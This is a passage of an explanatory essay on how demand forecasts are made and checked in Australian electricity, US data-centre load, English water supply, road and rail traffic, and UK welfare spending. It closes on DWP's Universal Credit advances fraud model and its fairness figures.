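Grid operators forecast wind and solar supply as well as demand. In Australia, the owners of large wind and solar farms may send the operator their own short-term forecasts of what each site can produce, and many buy these forecasts from specialist vendors. The operator's dispatch software uses them to calculate how much every other plant should generate.

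On 19 August 2025, one vendor's forecasts for 34 sites were wrongly set to zero from 11:45 to 12:15. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the electricity market in the eastern and southern states, traced the fault to a software update by the vendor. *AEMO declares Scheduling Error* (McArdle, 2025) reproduces AEMO's official notice.

The dispatch software therefore gave those sites a target of zero and scheduled other plants to fill the apparent gap. Most of the sites kept generating, because wind and sun were still available and no limit on their output applied at the time. AEMO put the surplus at about 1,550 MW. Its quarterly frequency report, quoted in WattClarity's *AEMO frequency monitoring report provides some details of frequency event* (2025), gave a difference of about 1,700 MW between targets and output at the worst moment.

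Too much generation raises the grid's frequency, which is normally 50 cycles a second and should stay below 50.15. The frequency passed that limit at 11:52, reached 50.21 at 12:06 and returned to the normal band after 19 minutes. By then AEMO had raised the reserves that pull frequency down, and the vendor had found the fault and withdrawn all its forecasts. AEMO's systems then switched automatically to AEMO's own wind and solar forecasts.

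The error spread because 34 sites depended on one supplier, and the automatic fallback started only once that supplier had withdrawn its figures. It was unrelated to how well anyone could predict clouds. Checking each forecast against the site's output five minutes earlier might have caught the error sooner. AEMO kept the sites on its own forecasts until it was satisfied that the risk had passed, and the supplier changed how it releases software.

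### How AEMO simulates a peak

AEMO also has to assess whether Australia will have enough generation over the next ten years. It publishes its assessment in the annual Electricity Statement of Opportunities, which governments and investors use when deciding what to build. The report gives a point forecast of electricity use for each year and a range for the highest demand in each summer and winter.

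AEMO's *Forecast Accuracy Report* (2024) describes the inputs to its electricity demand forecasts. The number of customers comes partly from population and household forecasts, so errors in those carry over into the demand forecast. Consultants supply the economic forecasts, and AEMO averaged two consultants' forecasts of rooftop solar. Large industrial users, such as smelters and paper mills, report their own plans. The inputs are mostly regressions, trends and other people's estimates, and the demand outlook relies much less on machine learning than the next day's forecast does.

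To forecast peak demand, AEMO simulates many versions of the same year, each with different weather and customer behaviour, and takes the half-hour of highest demand from each. It publishes the 10%, 50% and 90% POE levels, which in a set of 1,000 versions would be the 100th, 500th and 900th highest peaks. According to AEMO, maximum demand at the same temperature can differ by thousands of megawatts across the market, depending on factory shifts, mealtimes, shop promotions and whether the beach is pleasant.

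The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) assigns probabilities to weather and power station breakdowns, which it treats as random. It covers population, economic growth and the uptake of solar panels and electric cars through scenarios, without probabilities. Peak demand therefore has a one-in-ten chance of passing the central scenario's 10% probability of exceedance (POE) level only if that scenario is right. If a state gains more businesses than the scenario assumed, its peaks will pass the level more often.

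To test whether supply would be sufficient, AEMO then models demand for every half-hour of the year. It takes the weather patterns of the 13 years from 2010–11 to 2022–23 and scales the associated demand so that each summer and winter reaches the published peak at least once. Planners can then see how long a shortage might last and what time of day it would occur.

### What the accuracy reports found

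Under clause 3.13.3A(h) of Australia's National Electricity Rules, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) must report at least once a year on the accuracy of its demand and supply forecasts and on the improvements it will make to its next planning outlook. AEMO's *Forecasting Accuracy Reporting* lists a report for every year since 2015. The duty covers the planning forecasts behind the outlook, which its *Forecast Accuracy Reporting Methodology Report* (2024) distinguishes from the short-term forecasts AEMO uses to run the grid.

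The 2024 report assessed AEMO's 2023 forecasts. Queensland's summer peak came at 5 pm on 22 January 2024, the afternoon of the cloud bank, and reached 10,685 MW, just above the 10% POE level. AEMO attributed this largely to a hot El Niño summer with extreme humidity, which makes people run their air conditioners harder. By the time of the peak, the temperature at AEMO's reference station had fallen from 37.4°C to 28.1°C.

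One summer peak above the 10% level is weak evidence against the method, since it should happen about one year in ten. The other peaks are slightly stronger evidence. New South Wales's winter peak fell just below the 90% level after a mild winter. Victoria's winter peak exceeded the 10% level on an evening that was mild by the standard of the simulations, and AEMO had no ready explanation. Tasmania's summer peak was 53 MW below the 90% level, and it came on a hot day, whereas the simulations had put it on a day below 8°C. Across five states and two seasons, four of the ten peaks fell outside the range between the 10% and 90% levels, which should contain about eight. The states shared one year's weather, however, so this is too little evidence to reject the method.

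The size of a peak depends on how it is defined. For that half-hour in Queensland, AEMO gives 11,005 MW as generated, 10,575 MW after subtracting what power stations use themselves, and 10,685 MW after adding back the 110 MW saved by a scheme to cut customers' use. Powerlink's *2025 Transmission Annual Planning Report* (2025), from the company that runs the state's high-voltage lines, gives a 2024–25 peak of 9,974 MW on 22 January 2025. That figure measures power delivered from the transmission network, so comparing it with AEMO's would not show that Queensland's peak had fallen.

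AEMO's percentage errors for annual consumption, one year ahead, were as follows (minus means too low):

| Year | Whole market | Queensland | Tasmania |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| 2020–21 | −1.3% | −2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2021–22 | −5.0% | −5.2% | −1.4% |
| 2022–23 | 1.4% | 3.4% | 6.3% |
| 2023–24 | −2.0% | −6.1% | 3.7% |

AEMO reissued its 2021–22 forecast for the whole market with corrected data on business use, and the new version was off by only 1.1%. Tasmania's figures depend on a few large factories, and the shutdown of one of them accounted for almost all of the state's latest forecast error.

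AEMO could not fully explain its forecast errors, which is more concerning than their size. It estimated how much each measurable input, such as weather, solar panels, factories and network losses, had contributed. Based on these inputs, the 2023–24 forecast should have been about 1.4% too high, but it was 1.9% too low on the measure that includes power stations' own use. The remaining 3.3% had no measured cause, compared with 0.4% the year before. In Queensland, the unexplained part was 5.0% of the state's consumption, or 2,723 GWh.

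AEMO forecast that Victoria would use 42,721 GWh of electricity, and the state used 42,732 GWh, but this small difference hid larger errors that offset each other. Errors in the measured inputs made the forecast 3.8% too high, and an unexplained error of 3.8% lowered it again. AEMO's forecast for large industrial users was 19.9% too high. An aluminium smelter at Portland accounted for 650 GWh of that excess, because AEMO had not been told that it would keep running at a reduced rate.

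AEMO suspects that the causes of the unexplained part include humidity, a jump in business connections in Queensland, households switching from gas to electric heating, and smaller savings from energy efficiency than it had assumed. It also counted 222,302 electric cars, compared with a forecast of 155,001, although these still use little electricity in total. These explanations are plausible, but AEMO offered them after the fact, and only a later forecast that includes these causes can show which of them matter.

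AEMO grades its forecasts by how well they can be checked. It can compare the forecast number of new power stations with an exact count, but it cannot yet measure how much electricity efficiency schemes save, so it publishes no score for those savings. A forecast can therefore contain assumptions that are never scored, and their errors are included in the unexplained part of the forecast error.

The next report came out in December 2025 and covered the forecasts made in 2024. AEMO's *2025 Forecast Improvement Plan consultation* (2026) attributes the operator's latest changes to specific gaps in the accuracy of those forecasts and to structural changes in the power system. AEMO took public comments and settled the final plan in March 2026.

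The errors in the table are all for forecasts one year ahead, but the outlook covers ten years. PV Tech's *Australia's AEMO forecasts 229TWh of renewable energy generation by 2035* reports that AEMO forecast in 2025 that consumption from the grid would grow by 28%, from 178 TWh to about 229 TWh, by 2034–35, with data centres as a leading cause. The accuracy reports so far have not tested a forecast that far ahead. AEMO had already proposed separating data centres from its other customers so that their effect would at least be visible.

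### Data centres that may or may not arrive

ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, filed a preliminary forecast that peak demand would reach 367,790 MW in 2032. That is more than four times the record of 85,508 MW.

In Texas, a developer planning a data centre asks the local utility for a connection, the utility reports the request, and the grid operator adds the reported requests to its ordinary forecast. The total therefore does not come only from a model trained on past demand. The requests can overstate demand, because a developer may ask in several places and build in one, ask for more power than it will use, or take years longer than planned to fill the building. Developers and utilities also have an interest in the figures, because developers want a place in the queue and US utilities generally earn a regulated return on what they build.

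Demand forecasts depend heavily on how much planners discount the requests that utilities report. Suppose those requests total 10,000 MW. If developers build 40% of that and the finished sites draw 60% of what they requested, the sites will use 2,400 MW. If the shares are 60% and 80%, they will use 4,800 MW. Both pairs of assumptions seem reasonable, but the second requires twice as much generating capacity.

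Machine learning does not settle which pair is right. A model trained on past demand would not take the requests into account, and a model given the requests would count them in full unless it also had a record of what became of earlier ones. An operator could in principle train a model on such a record, but it would need thousands of requests from a period resembling the present, each tracked through to metered demand, and operators have only begun to collect them.

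PJM, which runs the grid across 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington DC, has started. Boyd (2026), in *Data Center Accuracy Report*, told a PJM committee that the operator often gets questions about how certain these additions are, and that it would publish a comparison with actual load every May. The first, PJM's *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026), compares July 2025 with the forecast PJM had published at the start of that year. Only four zones have figures for both:

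| Zone | Forecast (MW) | Actual (MW) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion (mainly Virginia) | 4,970 | 5,563 | −10.7% |
| American Electric Power | 1,761 | 1,726 | +2.0% |
| Commonwealth Edison (Chicago area) | 546 | 623 | −12.4% |
| Public Service Electric & Gas (New Jersey) | 289 | 255 | +13.3% |
| Total of the four | 7,566 | 8,167 | −7.4% |

The actual load was about 600 MW higher than forecast, and nearly all of the difference was in Dominion's zone, which includes the world's largest cluster of data centres. The argument over data centres, by contrast, is mostly about forecasts that look too high. PJM gives Dominion 68.1% of the observed load and 64.3% of the forecast. Dominion's 5,563 MW is 68.1% of 8,167 MW, so 8,167 MW is the observed load.

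The comparison is rough. The utilities supplied both the requests and the actual figures. Boyd notes that the forecasts may include large customers other than data centres. Another 169 MW of the forecast was for four zones with no published actual figure, in one case because a single customer made up the whole load.

The July 2025 result is also very weak evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2030 will be. Every site that drew power in July 2025 was already built or close to opening when PJM made that forecast, so the main uncertainty was how fast each would fill up. For 2030 and after, the main uncertainty is whether the sites will exist at all. PJM's chart of large additions for the years to 2036 has a scale that runs up to 60,000 MW, more than seven times the July 2025 load. Dominion's share also falls from 68% in 2025 to about a third in the 2030s, so much of the growth is in zones where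 PJM has little or no record of actual load.

The accuracy report and the sceptics can both be right, because utilities can underestimate the load of data centres that are nearly finished and still forward requests for many that nobody will build. PJM has already lowered its nearer-term forecasts, cutting the one for the summer 2027 peak from about 164 GW to about 160 GW. The 4 GW cut is 2.4% of the earlier forecast and roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors.

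### What a high forecast costs

Customers can pay for a wrong forecast before anyone builds anything. PJM holds auctions in which owners of power stations promise to have them available in a future year, and it buys enough promises to cover the forecast peak plus a margin. All winners receive the same price, so a higher forecast raises the price of every megawatt, including those PJM would have bought anyway.

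If an operator buys 100,000 MW at $250 per megawatt per day, it pays $9.1 billion a year. If a higher forecast leads it to buy 103,000 MW, and the price rises to $300 because spare plants are scarce, it pays $11.3 billion. Only about $330 million of the increase is for the extra 3,000 MW, and the other $1.8 billion comes from the higher price on the first 100,000 MW.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributed to data centres about $23.1 billion of the roughly $47.2 billion total cost of the three auctions for 2025/26 to 2027/28. Only part of that $23.1 billion comes from forecast data centres, because the figure also counts those already running. The estimate depends on what the auctions would have cost without data centres, which nobody can observe. But forecast demand clearly raises auction prices, and households pay part of the bill whether or not the data centres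 are built.

There is a serious argument for planning for more demand than the central forecast. Power stations and lines take years to build, often longer than a data centre, and a shortage on a hot evening can mean blackouts. As in the school example, a shortage does far more harm than a surplus, so a planner should aim above the middle of the range. But this requires a forecast with a range, and a total of reported requests can't be treated as its 90th percentile. A planner who wants a safety margin can add it openly to an unbiased central forecast. PJM's annual comparison will eventually help with this. By 2030 it should have five summers of results, enough to start checking the forecasts now in dispute.

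### Water

Water companies make the same two kinds of forecast. Some use learned models to forecast the next day's demand in each district from the weather, the day of the week and recent use. They use the forecasts to fill reservoirs when electricity is cheap, and they look for a burst pipe when the flow at 3 am is far above the forecast. As with electricity, companies can check the forecasts against actual demand every day, and a week of poor forecasts does little harm.

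The long plans look quite different. In England, companies draw up a water resources plan every five years that looks at least 25 years ahead, and the core of it is multiplication:

demand = people × litres per person + business use + leaks

The company then adds a safety margin, known as headroom, to allow for errors in its estimates of both demand and supply. Machine learning plays little part in most of this process. The plan depends on how many people will live in the area, how much water each will use and how many leaks the company will fix.

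A water company might expect to serve 1 million people in 25 years. The government wants average use in England to fall from roughly 140 litres per person per day to 110 by 2050, and the company plans to meet that target. Its households would then need 110 million litres a day. Adding 30 million for businesses and 30 million for leaks brings the total to 170 million, and a 5% margin adds 8.5 million.

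If people cut their use only to 125 litres a day each, households will need 15 million litres a day more than planned, nearly twice the margin. If the population is also 5% larger than projected, the gap grows to more than 21 million litres a day. The margin was meant to cover ordinary forecasting errors, but most of this gap comes from treating a policy target as a forecast.

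## Forecasts of road and rail traffic

Transport planners often have to forecast traffic for a road or railway that does not exist yet. Because there are no past counts to extend, they usually calculate the traffic from where people live and work. Most use the four-step travel demand model, which is decades old. Researchers have been replacing parts of it with machine learning, but most evidence on forecasting errors comes from forecasts made with the older methods.

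### The four steps

Planners divide a region into zones. Suppose a developer finishes an estate of 2,000 homes, which the analyst treats as one zone.

1. **Trip generation.** The analyst estimates how many trips start and end in each zone, based on its households, cars and jobs. At five trips per home, the estate produces 10,000 trips a day.
2. **Trip distribution.** She shares the trips out among destinations, sending more to places with many jobs and fewer to places far away. Suppose the town centre has 20,000 jobs and is 20 minutes away, and a business park has 10,000 jobs and is 10 minutes away. If she weights each place by jobs divided by minutes, both score 1,000 and each gets 5,000 trips.
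3. **Mode choice.** She splits the trips between car and bus with a formula such as share by car = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d measures how much better the car is. If the car to the centre is ten minutes faster and surveys suggest that each minute is worth 0.1, then d is 1. About 73% of people drive, which makes 3,650 car trips.
4. **Assignment.** A program sends each car along its quickest route, recalculates journey times as the roads fill up, and repeats this until no driver could save time by switching.

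Errors multiply from step to step. If the number of trips, the share going to the centre and the share going by car are each 10% too high, the forecast of car traffic to the centre will be 33% too high. The inputs, which include future homes, jobs and fuel prices, are also forecasts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *Interpretable long-term traffic modelling on national road networks using theory-informed deep learning* that the model treats the steps as largely independent, although people's choices of destination, transport and route depend on each other.

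### Where machine learning has entered

Much recent research predicts traffic minutes or hours ahead using road sensors. These forecasts help operators manage congestion but don't help decide what to build. "Long-term" in this research can mean a few days. According to *A comparative study of deep learning and ensemble learning* (2025), forecasting further ahead remains an open problem. Its tests used three years of data from a single location.

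For mode choice, researchers have trained classifiers on travel surveys to replace the formula in step 3. *Machine Learning in Mode Choice Prediction* (2025) offers one for direct use in the models of US metropolitan planning organisations, the regional bodies that plan transport. *A prediction and behavioural analysis of machine learning methods* (2023) cautions that such a model should be judged on whether planners can interpret its behaviour as well as on its predictive accuracy. A classifier trained only on data from today's bus fares may predict today's choices very well but give implausible predictions of how people would travel if the fare were halved.

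Researchers have also trained neural networks to approximate the results of traffic assignment, which takes a long time to simulate on a large network. A planner could then compare hundreds of road layouts instead of a handful.

Li and colleagues went further and rebuilt most of the model as one neural network, DeepDemand. For each stretch of major road in England, a search program finds the small areas within an hour's drive on either side and keeps only the pairs whose fastest connecting route uses that stretch. The network scores each pair from figures such as population, jobs and car ownership, reduces the score for longer journeys, and adds up the results to estimate daily traffic.

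The researchers trained and tested DeepDemand on 5,088 road segments, which carried 25,243 vehicles a day on average. On segments left out of training, its average error was 7,406 vehicles a day, or about 29% of the average volume. A simple gravity formula, which weights places by size and distance, had an error of 9,399. When the researchers left whole regions out of training, DeepDemand's error rose only to 7,669, while a random forest's rose from 8,389 to 10,211.

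The test shows that the network can estimate traffic in places it was not trained on, but not that it can forecast later years. The researchers combined the counts from 2017 to 2024 into one figure per segment, so they did not test predictions of later years. They did not compare the network with a full four-step model, and its estimates come without a range. They also used official population projections to project future traffic, but nobody can check those traffic forecasts against actual counts yet.

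*Data-driven transport modelling without overfit* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It keeps the steps of the traditional model and learns their weights from observed traffic flows, so that planners can compare the weights with survey results. So far the model covers only private cars.

These papers propose uses in planning, which is weaker evidence of adoption than an agency approving a road based on such a model. Li and colleagues report no such decision for DeepDemand. Older practice is better documented. The largest collection of road forecasts with known outcomes contains 1,291 forecasts and records the method for 615 of them. All 615 came from travel models, trends in traffic counts, population growth or professional judgement.

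### How wrong the forecasts have been

Transport researchers usually reverse the Department for Education's sign convention, so a minus sign means that fewer people travelled than forecast. They also divide by the forecast instead of the outcome. If a railway carries half its forecast passengers, the error is −50% by their method and +100% by the Department's.

Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, compared first-year traffic with the forecast available when governments decided to build, for 27 rail and 183 road projects completed in 14 countries between 1969 and 1998. The main evidence on toll roads is a set of 104 roads, bridges and tunnels that Robert Bain and colleagues compiled for the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's. Bain revisited it in *Error and optimism bias in toll road traffic forecasts* (2009), and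 Harvey summarises the results in *Traffic forecasting performance of PPP and toll roads* (2019). The largest collection, 1,291 road projects from six US states and four European countries, is in the National Academies' *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (2020), also known as NCHRP Report 934.

| Projects | Average error (bias) | Typical size of error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 rail projects, without two outliers (Flyvbjerg and colleagues) | −51.4% | standard deviation 28 points |
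| All 27 rail projects (Flyvbjerg and colleagues) | −39.5% | standard deviation 52 points |
| 183 road projects (Flyvbjerg and colleagues) | +9.5% | standard deviation 44 points; half were off by more than 20% |
| 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels (Harvey) | −23% | standard deviation 26 points |
| 1,291 road projects (National Academies) | −5.6% | 17% on average, ignoring signs |

Bias and typical error need separate columns because they cause different problems. The road forecasts in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' sample were only slightly too low on average, but the forecast for any single road could easily have been off by 40%. The rail forecasts were nearly always too high. Bangkok's Skytrain, for example, opened with platforms too long for its trains because the forecast was 2.5 times the actual number of passengers.

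Average traffic on the toll roads rose from 77% of the forecast in the first year to only 80% in the fifth. This is little evidence for the argument, which supporters of new rail lines often make, that the first year is an unfair test because passengers take time to change their habits. Toll road traffic may fall even further short of forecasts than these figures suggest, because the sample probably contains too many roads with good credit ratings.

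More recent road forecasts appear more accurate. In the National Academies' data, the average absolute error was 30% for projects that opened before 1990 and 14% for those that opened after 2012. Better models may be part of the reason, but agencies tended to keep old records only for major projects, while the recent records include a lot of routine resurfacing, which is easier to forecast. The sample is not random, and it is unclear how much of the improvement is real.

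The recession after 2008 explains the small average shortfall in traffic. *Accuracy and Uncertainty in Traffic and Transit Ridership Forecasts* (Hoque, 2022) estimates that without the extra unemployment, traffic on the same 1,291 projects would have been about 1% above forecast. The spread of errors was still wide.

Hoque examined 164 large public transport projects and found that ridership was on average 24.6% below forecast. Part of the shortfall came from changed conditions. Between 2012 and 2018, bus ridership in US metropolitan areas fell by almost 15% and rail ridership by about 4%, although the population and economy were growing. Hoque attributes the decline mainly to ride-hailing, shared bikes and scooters, cheaper petrol and higher fares.

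Danish road forecasts underestimated traffic after the oil crises of the 1970s. Traffic had fallen during the crises, and forecasters adjusted their models as though the fall would last. Traffic then boomed, and the average error grew from 3% to 55% between the late 1970s and the late 1980s.

Many of these errors would not have changed what was built. The National Academies calculated that about 95% of the forecasts were accurate enough to give the right number of lanes. Traffic on 1% of road segments needed more lanes than the forecast implied, and 4% of segments could have had fewer. This is reassuring for ordinary road schemes, but it does not apply to a metro line that attracts half its forecast passengers.

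### Optimism, deception or selection

Forecasts for railways and toll roads have consistently been too high, which suggests a cause other than random error. Random errors would make some forecasts too high and others too low, as happens with ordinary roads.

Planners may simply be optimistic. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked on a team writing a school curriculum, whose members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. A colleague who knew of similar projects recalled that about 40% of those teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and took eight years. In experiments, people also forecast better when first asked about similar cases. However, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no improvement in rail forecasts over thirty years, which is evidence against optimism as the explanation because honest forecasters should learn from their mistakes. But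 they can learn only if somebody keeps the old forecasts and compares them with the outcomes, and the National Academies found that agencies rarely did this.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues favour the explanation that rail promoters inflate forecasts to win approval. Rail projects usually compete harder for money than roads do, so their promoters have more to gain from a high forecast. They collected stated reasons for forecasting errors on 234 projects. "Deliberately slanted forecasts" was one of the two most common reasons for rail, while the common reasons for roads were technical, such as out-of-date data and developers not using land as planned.

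This evidence suggests intent but does not prove it. The reasons came from both project managers and other researchers, and the data don't allow the two to be fully separated. Flyvbjerg and colleagues warn that what people say they do often differs from what they actually do.

*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) showed that the pattern could also arise without optimism or deceit. Suppose ten cities each propose a tram line, and each line would in fact carry 10,000 passengers a day. The forecasters are honest but imprecise, so five forecasts come out at 8,000 and five at 12,000. The government funds the five highest. Every line that opens falls 17% short of its forecast, although the ten forecasts were right on average. Researchers never see the low forecasts, because nobody builds those lines.

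Some selection bias is bound to appear whenever governments use forecasts to choose projects. Eliasson and Fosgerau's examples from a database of projects suggest that it can be large. It would be stronger for rail than for roads if rail funding depends more on the forecast, so the difference between the two does not by itself prove deception. But selection alone probably cannot explain an average shortfall of about half, because honest forecasts would very often have to be double the actual traffic.

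Each explanation calls for a different response. Showing optimistic planners the record of similar projects may help them, but a promoter who wants a high number will ignore it. Selection bias remains even if everyone is honest and well informed, so a government has to expect the projects that look best to fall short of their forecasts.

### What a model inherits

Whether machine learning repeats these biases depends on what it learns from. A neural network trained to imitate a four-step model will copy that model's errors, because it learns only from the model's output. A network trained on traffic counts avoids this problem, but it still needs forecasts of homes and jobs to predict traffic in 2040. If a promoter supplies inflated figures for a new business district, even an accurate network will forecast too much traffic.

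The National Academies tested how much inputs matter by correcting them in the forecasts for individual projects. Traffic on a bypass in Cynthiana, Kentucky, was 27% below forecast, and correcting the inputs reduced the gap to 8%. The largest mistake was in the forecast of traffic entering from outside the area. For a bridge in Palm City, Florida, correcting the inputs reduced the gap only from 60% to 56%. The National Academies conclude that inputs explain most of the error in four of five cases, but in their summary figures only Cynthiana's error falls by more than half.

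Selection causes a subtler problem when analysts train a model only on funded projects. Suppose an analyst trains one on the forecast and actual passenger numbers of the five tram lines that opened. The model learns to multiply any forecast by 0.83, which is right for funded lines. For one of the rejected lines, it would lower a forecast of 8,000 to about 6,700, although the true figure was 10,000.

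A record of past forecasts is valuable if it also contains the outcomes, because an analyst can then measure the bias in the forecasts and correct for it.

### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend starting with similar projects instead of the details of the one at hand. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.
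2. Work out how far the outcomes in that class differed from their forecasts.
3. Place the new project in that distribution and adjust its forecast.

Suppose a city forecasts 100,000 passengers a day for its first metro line. If it adjusts that forecast using the 25 rail projects in the table, it expects 51.4% fewer, or 48,600. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 80% interval runs from about 12,600 to 84,600, all below the original forecast.

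The result depends heavily on the reference class. Including the two German outliers changes the central figure to 60,500. A promoter can argue for whichever class gives a more favorable figure, or raise the original forecast, expecting someone to cut it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that the method can miss unprecedented outcomes, and that no forecasting technique will help where planners want a biased number. When they wrote, they had found no genuine reference class forecast of travel demand.

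A uniform correction, like halving every rail forecast, does not change how rail proposals rank against each other. It helps when a project has to pass a fixed test, such as benefits greater than costs, or compete with a road.

### A range for 50,000 vehicles a day

With more data, an analyst can build a range that changes with the size and type of the project. The National Academies did this with quantile regression. Ordinary regression fits one line through the middle of the data, while quantile regression uses the quantile loss described earlier to fit a line for each percentile. Each data point is one past road segment, with its forecast on one axis and its counted traffic on the other.

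For a forecast F, in vehicles a day, the simplest version of the model gives:

5th percentile = −827 + 0.624 × F

median = 37 + 0.941 × F

95th percentile = 2,940 + 1.421 × F

For F = 50,000, the planner replaces the single figure with a central estimate of about 47,100 and a 90% interval from about 30,400 to 74,000. The model's lines for the 20th and 80th percentiles give a 60% interval from about 40,000 to 54,100.

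Suppose the road would need an extra lane in each direction if traffic passed 60,000. The chance of needing the lanes is between 5% and 20%, because 60,000 is between the 80th and 95th percentiles. The planner can weigh that chance against the cost of widening the road later, which is usually much higher than the cost of building the lanes at the start.

A fuller version of the model includes details the forecaster knows in advance. For a new freeway opening in ten years, forecast with a travel model when unemployment is 4%, the National Academies give a 60% interval of 45,000 to 54,000. The range is narrower because past forecasts for freeways, and forecasts made with travel models, were more accurate. But the published coefficients put the 5th percentile for this road at about 45,300, above the 20th at about 44,500, which is impossible. Fitting each percentile's line separately can cause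 this error, so the outer percentiles of this version need checking before planners rely on them.

In Hoque, Erhardt and colleagues (2021), *Estimating the uncertainty of traffic forecasts from their historical accuracy*, the extra details make a similar difference for a smaller road. With them, a five-year forecast of 30,000 vehicles on an existing main road has a 90% interval of 19,000 to 36,000, compared with about 17,900 to 45,600 in the simple version.

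Hoque applied the same method to public transport, where actual use is much lower relative to the forecast. For a forecast of 30,000 riders a day, the simple equations give a median of about 16,800 and a 90% interval from 8,700 to 31,300. The forecast is close to the top of the interval, so a city that plans for 30,000 riders is planning for nearly the best case.

These ranges are based on the errors of past forecasts, so they will contain the stated share of future outcomes only if new forecasts have similar errors. The road data stop at projects that opened in 2017, before the pandemic changed commuting. The National Academies recommend that each agency fit the lines to its own record, which requires it to keep its forecasts and count the traffic afterwards. Conformal prediction, a newer way to build ranges from past errors, requires the same records.

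Bain (2016), in *Travel Demand Forecasts*, insists that analysts correct for bias before they measure random error. Even a wide range would mislead if it were centred on an inflated forecast. This matters most for toll roads, where investors lend against the forecast and some shortfalls have led to lawsuits.

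## Predictions in welfare and children's services

Welfare agencies still forecast caseloads for their budgets mostly with rates, regressions and judgement, but some also use machine learning to score individuals and decide which claims to check or which families to visit.

### How the UK forecasts benefit spending

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's independent fiscal watchdog, makes the official forecast. Incapacity benefits, which replace income for people of working age who find it hard to work because of ill health, show how the forecast works. The starting point resembles the population identity:

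people on the benefit next year = people on it now + people joining − people leaving

The number joining is a product of three things:

people joining = initial claims × share who see the claim through × share approved

In a hypothetical year, 600,000 people claim a benefit, 60% complete their claims and assessors approve 70% of those, so 252,000 people start receiving it. If the completion rate rises to 70% and the approval rate to 80%, 336,000 people start receiving it, a third more from the same number of claims.

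Much the same happened in the UK. The OBR calculated in its *Welfare trends report* (2024) that extra claims explained only 20% of the rise in people joining between 2010–11 and 2022–23. Fewer people dropping out explained 30%, and higher approval rates nearly half. Some of that probably came from easier assessment criteria and better advice to claimants, which a forecast based only on the nation's health would have missed. The share of working-age people on these benefits rose from 4.9% in 2017–18 to 7.0% in 2023–24, and the OBR forecast a record 7.9% for 2028–29.

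The OBR forecasts the number of people joining benefits mainly with a microsimulation model, which applies estimated probabilities of events such as approval to individual records and adds up the results. The probabilities are estimated from 2022–23 data, and the OBR adjusts the model's output to reflect new policies and its own judgement. The method is closer to the cohort method than to a random forest. The OBR warns that the model could be too pessimistic or too optimistic if health or the job market changes, which is the usual risk of relying on data from one short period.

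The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares three earlier figures for total welfare spending in 2024–25 with the actual £314.8 billion. A minus sign means that the forecast was too low:

| Made in | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 (pandemic scenario) | £269.7 billion | −14.3% |
| March 2023 | £307.0 billion | −2.5% |
| March 2024 | £315.1 billion | +0.1% |

Higher inflation and earnings, which push up benefit rates, explain £5.5 billion of the £7.8 billion shortfall in the March 2023 forecast. The forecasting method accounts for another £1.9 billion. The March 2024 figure was partly a matter of luck, because the method set spending £1.0 billion too low and later policy changes then cut spending by £1.3 billion.

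An accurate total can also hide errors in the forecasts for particular benefits. According to *Further information on health and disability benefit spending at Spring Budget 2024* (2024), the OBR raised its caseload forecasts in November 2022 and March 2023 because more people were claiming than it had expected. In November 2023 it lowered its growth forecast, assuming that part of the rise in claims came from the cost of living. By March 2024 it expected health and disability spending to grow 38%, from £65.7 billion in 2023–24 to £90.9 billion in 2028–29.

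In the same release, the OBR corrected a table that had overstated health and disability spending on working-age adults by an average of £5.2 billion a year and understated spending on pensioners by the same amount. It made the correction while answering an outside request for more detail. The overall forecast did not change, but arguments about working-age claimants that relied on the old table used the wrong figure.

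Parliament also sets a cap on part of welfare spending. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 29th January 2025* (2025) gave the OBR's assessment that spending would exceed the cap and its margin by £8.6 billion in 2024–25, mainly because of Universal Credit (the main working-age benefit) and disability benefits. The minister added that the likely scale of the breach had been known since March 2023 and that the previous government had done nothing. A new government has an incentive to blame its predecessor, but if the date is right, the forecast gave two years' warning and the failure was in how ministers responded.

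Fraud and error also affect the totals, and the OBR (2026) devoted its next welfare trends report to forecasting them. The total for fraud and error depends on thousands of decisions about individual claims, some of which involve machine learning.

### The model that checks Universal Credit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit can ask for an advance, money paid before their first regular payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million of these in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each. Some requests are fraudulent, for example because the claimant gave false details. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, describes the machine learning model used to detect them. It was then the only such model the department ran at scale.

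UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that DWP's model learned from past claims and fraud referrals. It scores each payment request, and the high-risk ones go to an employee, who reviews the evidence and approves or declines the payment. The employee does not see the score or know that the model sent the case. DWP also refers some requests that the model rated low-risk, so a referral is not in itself a sign of guilt. This protects against automation bias much better than showing employees the score would. The system also differs from Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts automatically from averaged incomes.

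The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found that staff confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often among high-risk requests as in a random sample. It built the sample by combining random high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". The department must have sampled both groups at the same rate or reweighted the results, because in a half-and-half mix the high-risk group's rate could be at most twice the average. Fraud counted as confirmed when an employee declined the payment, so the test measures the model against staff judgement.

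The fairness assessment compares how often the model refers each group's requests and how often staff then decline them. A value of 2 means twice the comparison group's rate.

| Group | Compared with | Referred | Referral correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
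| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
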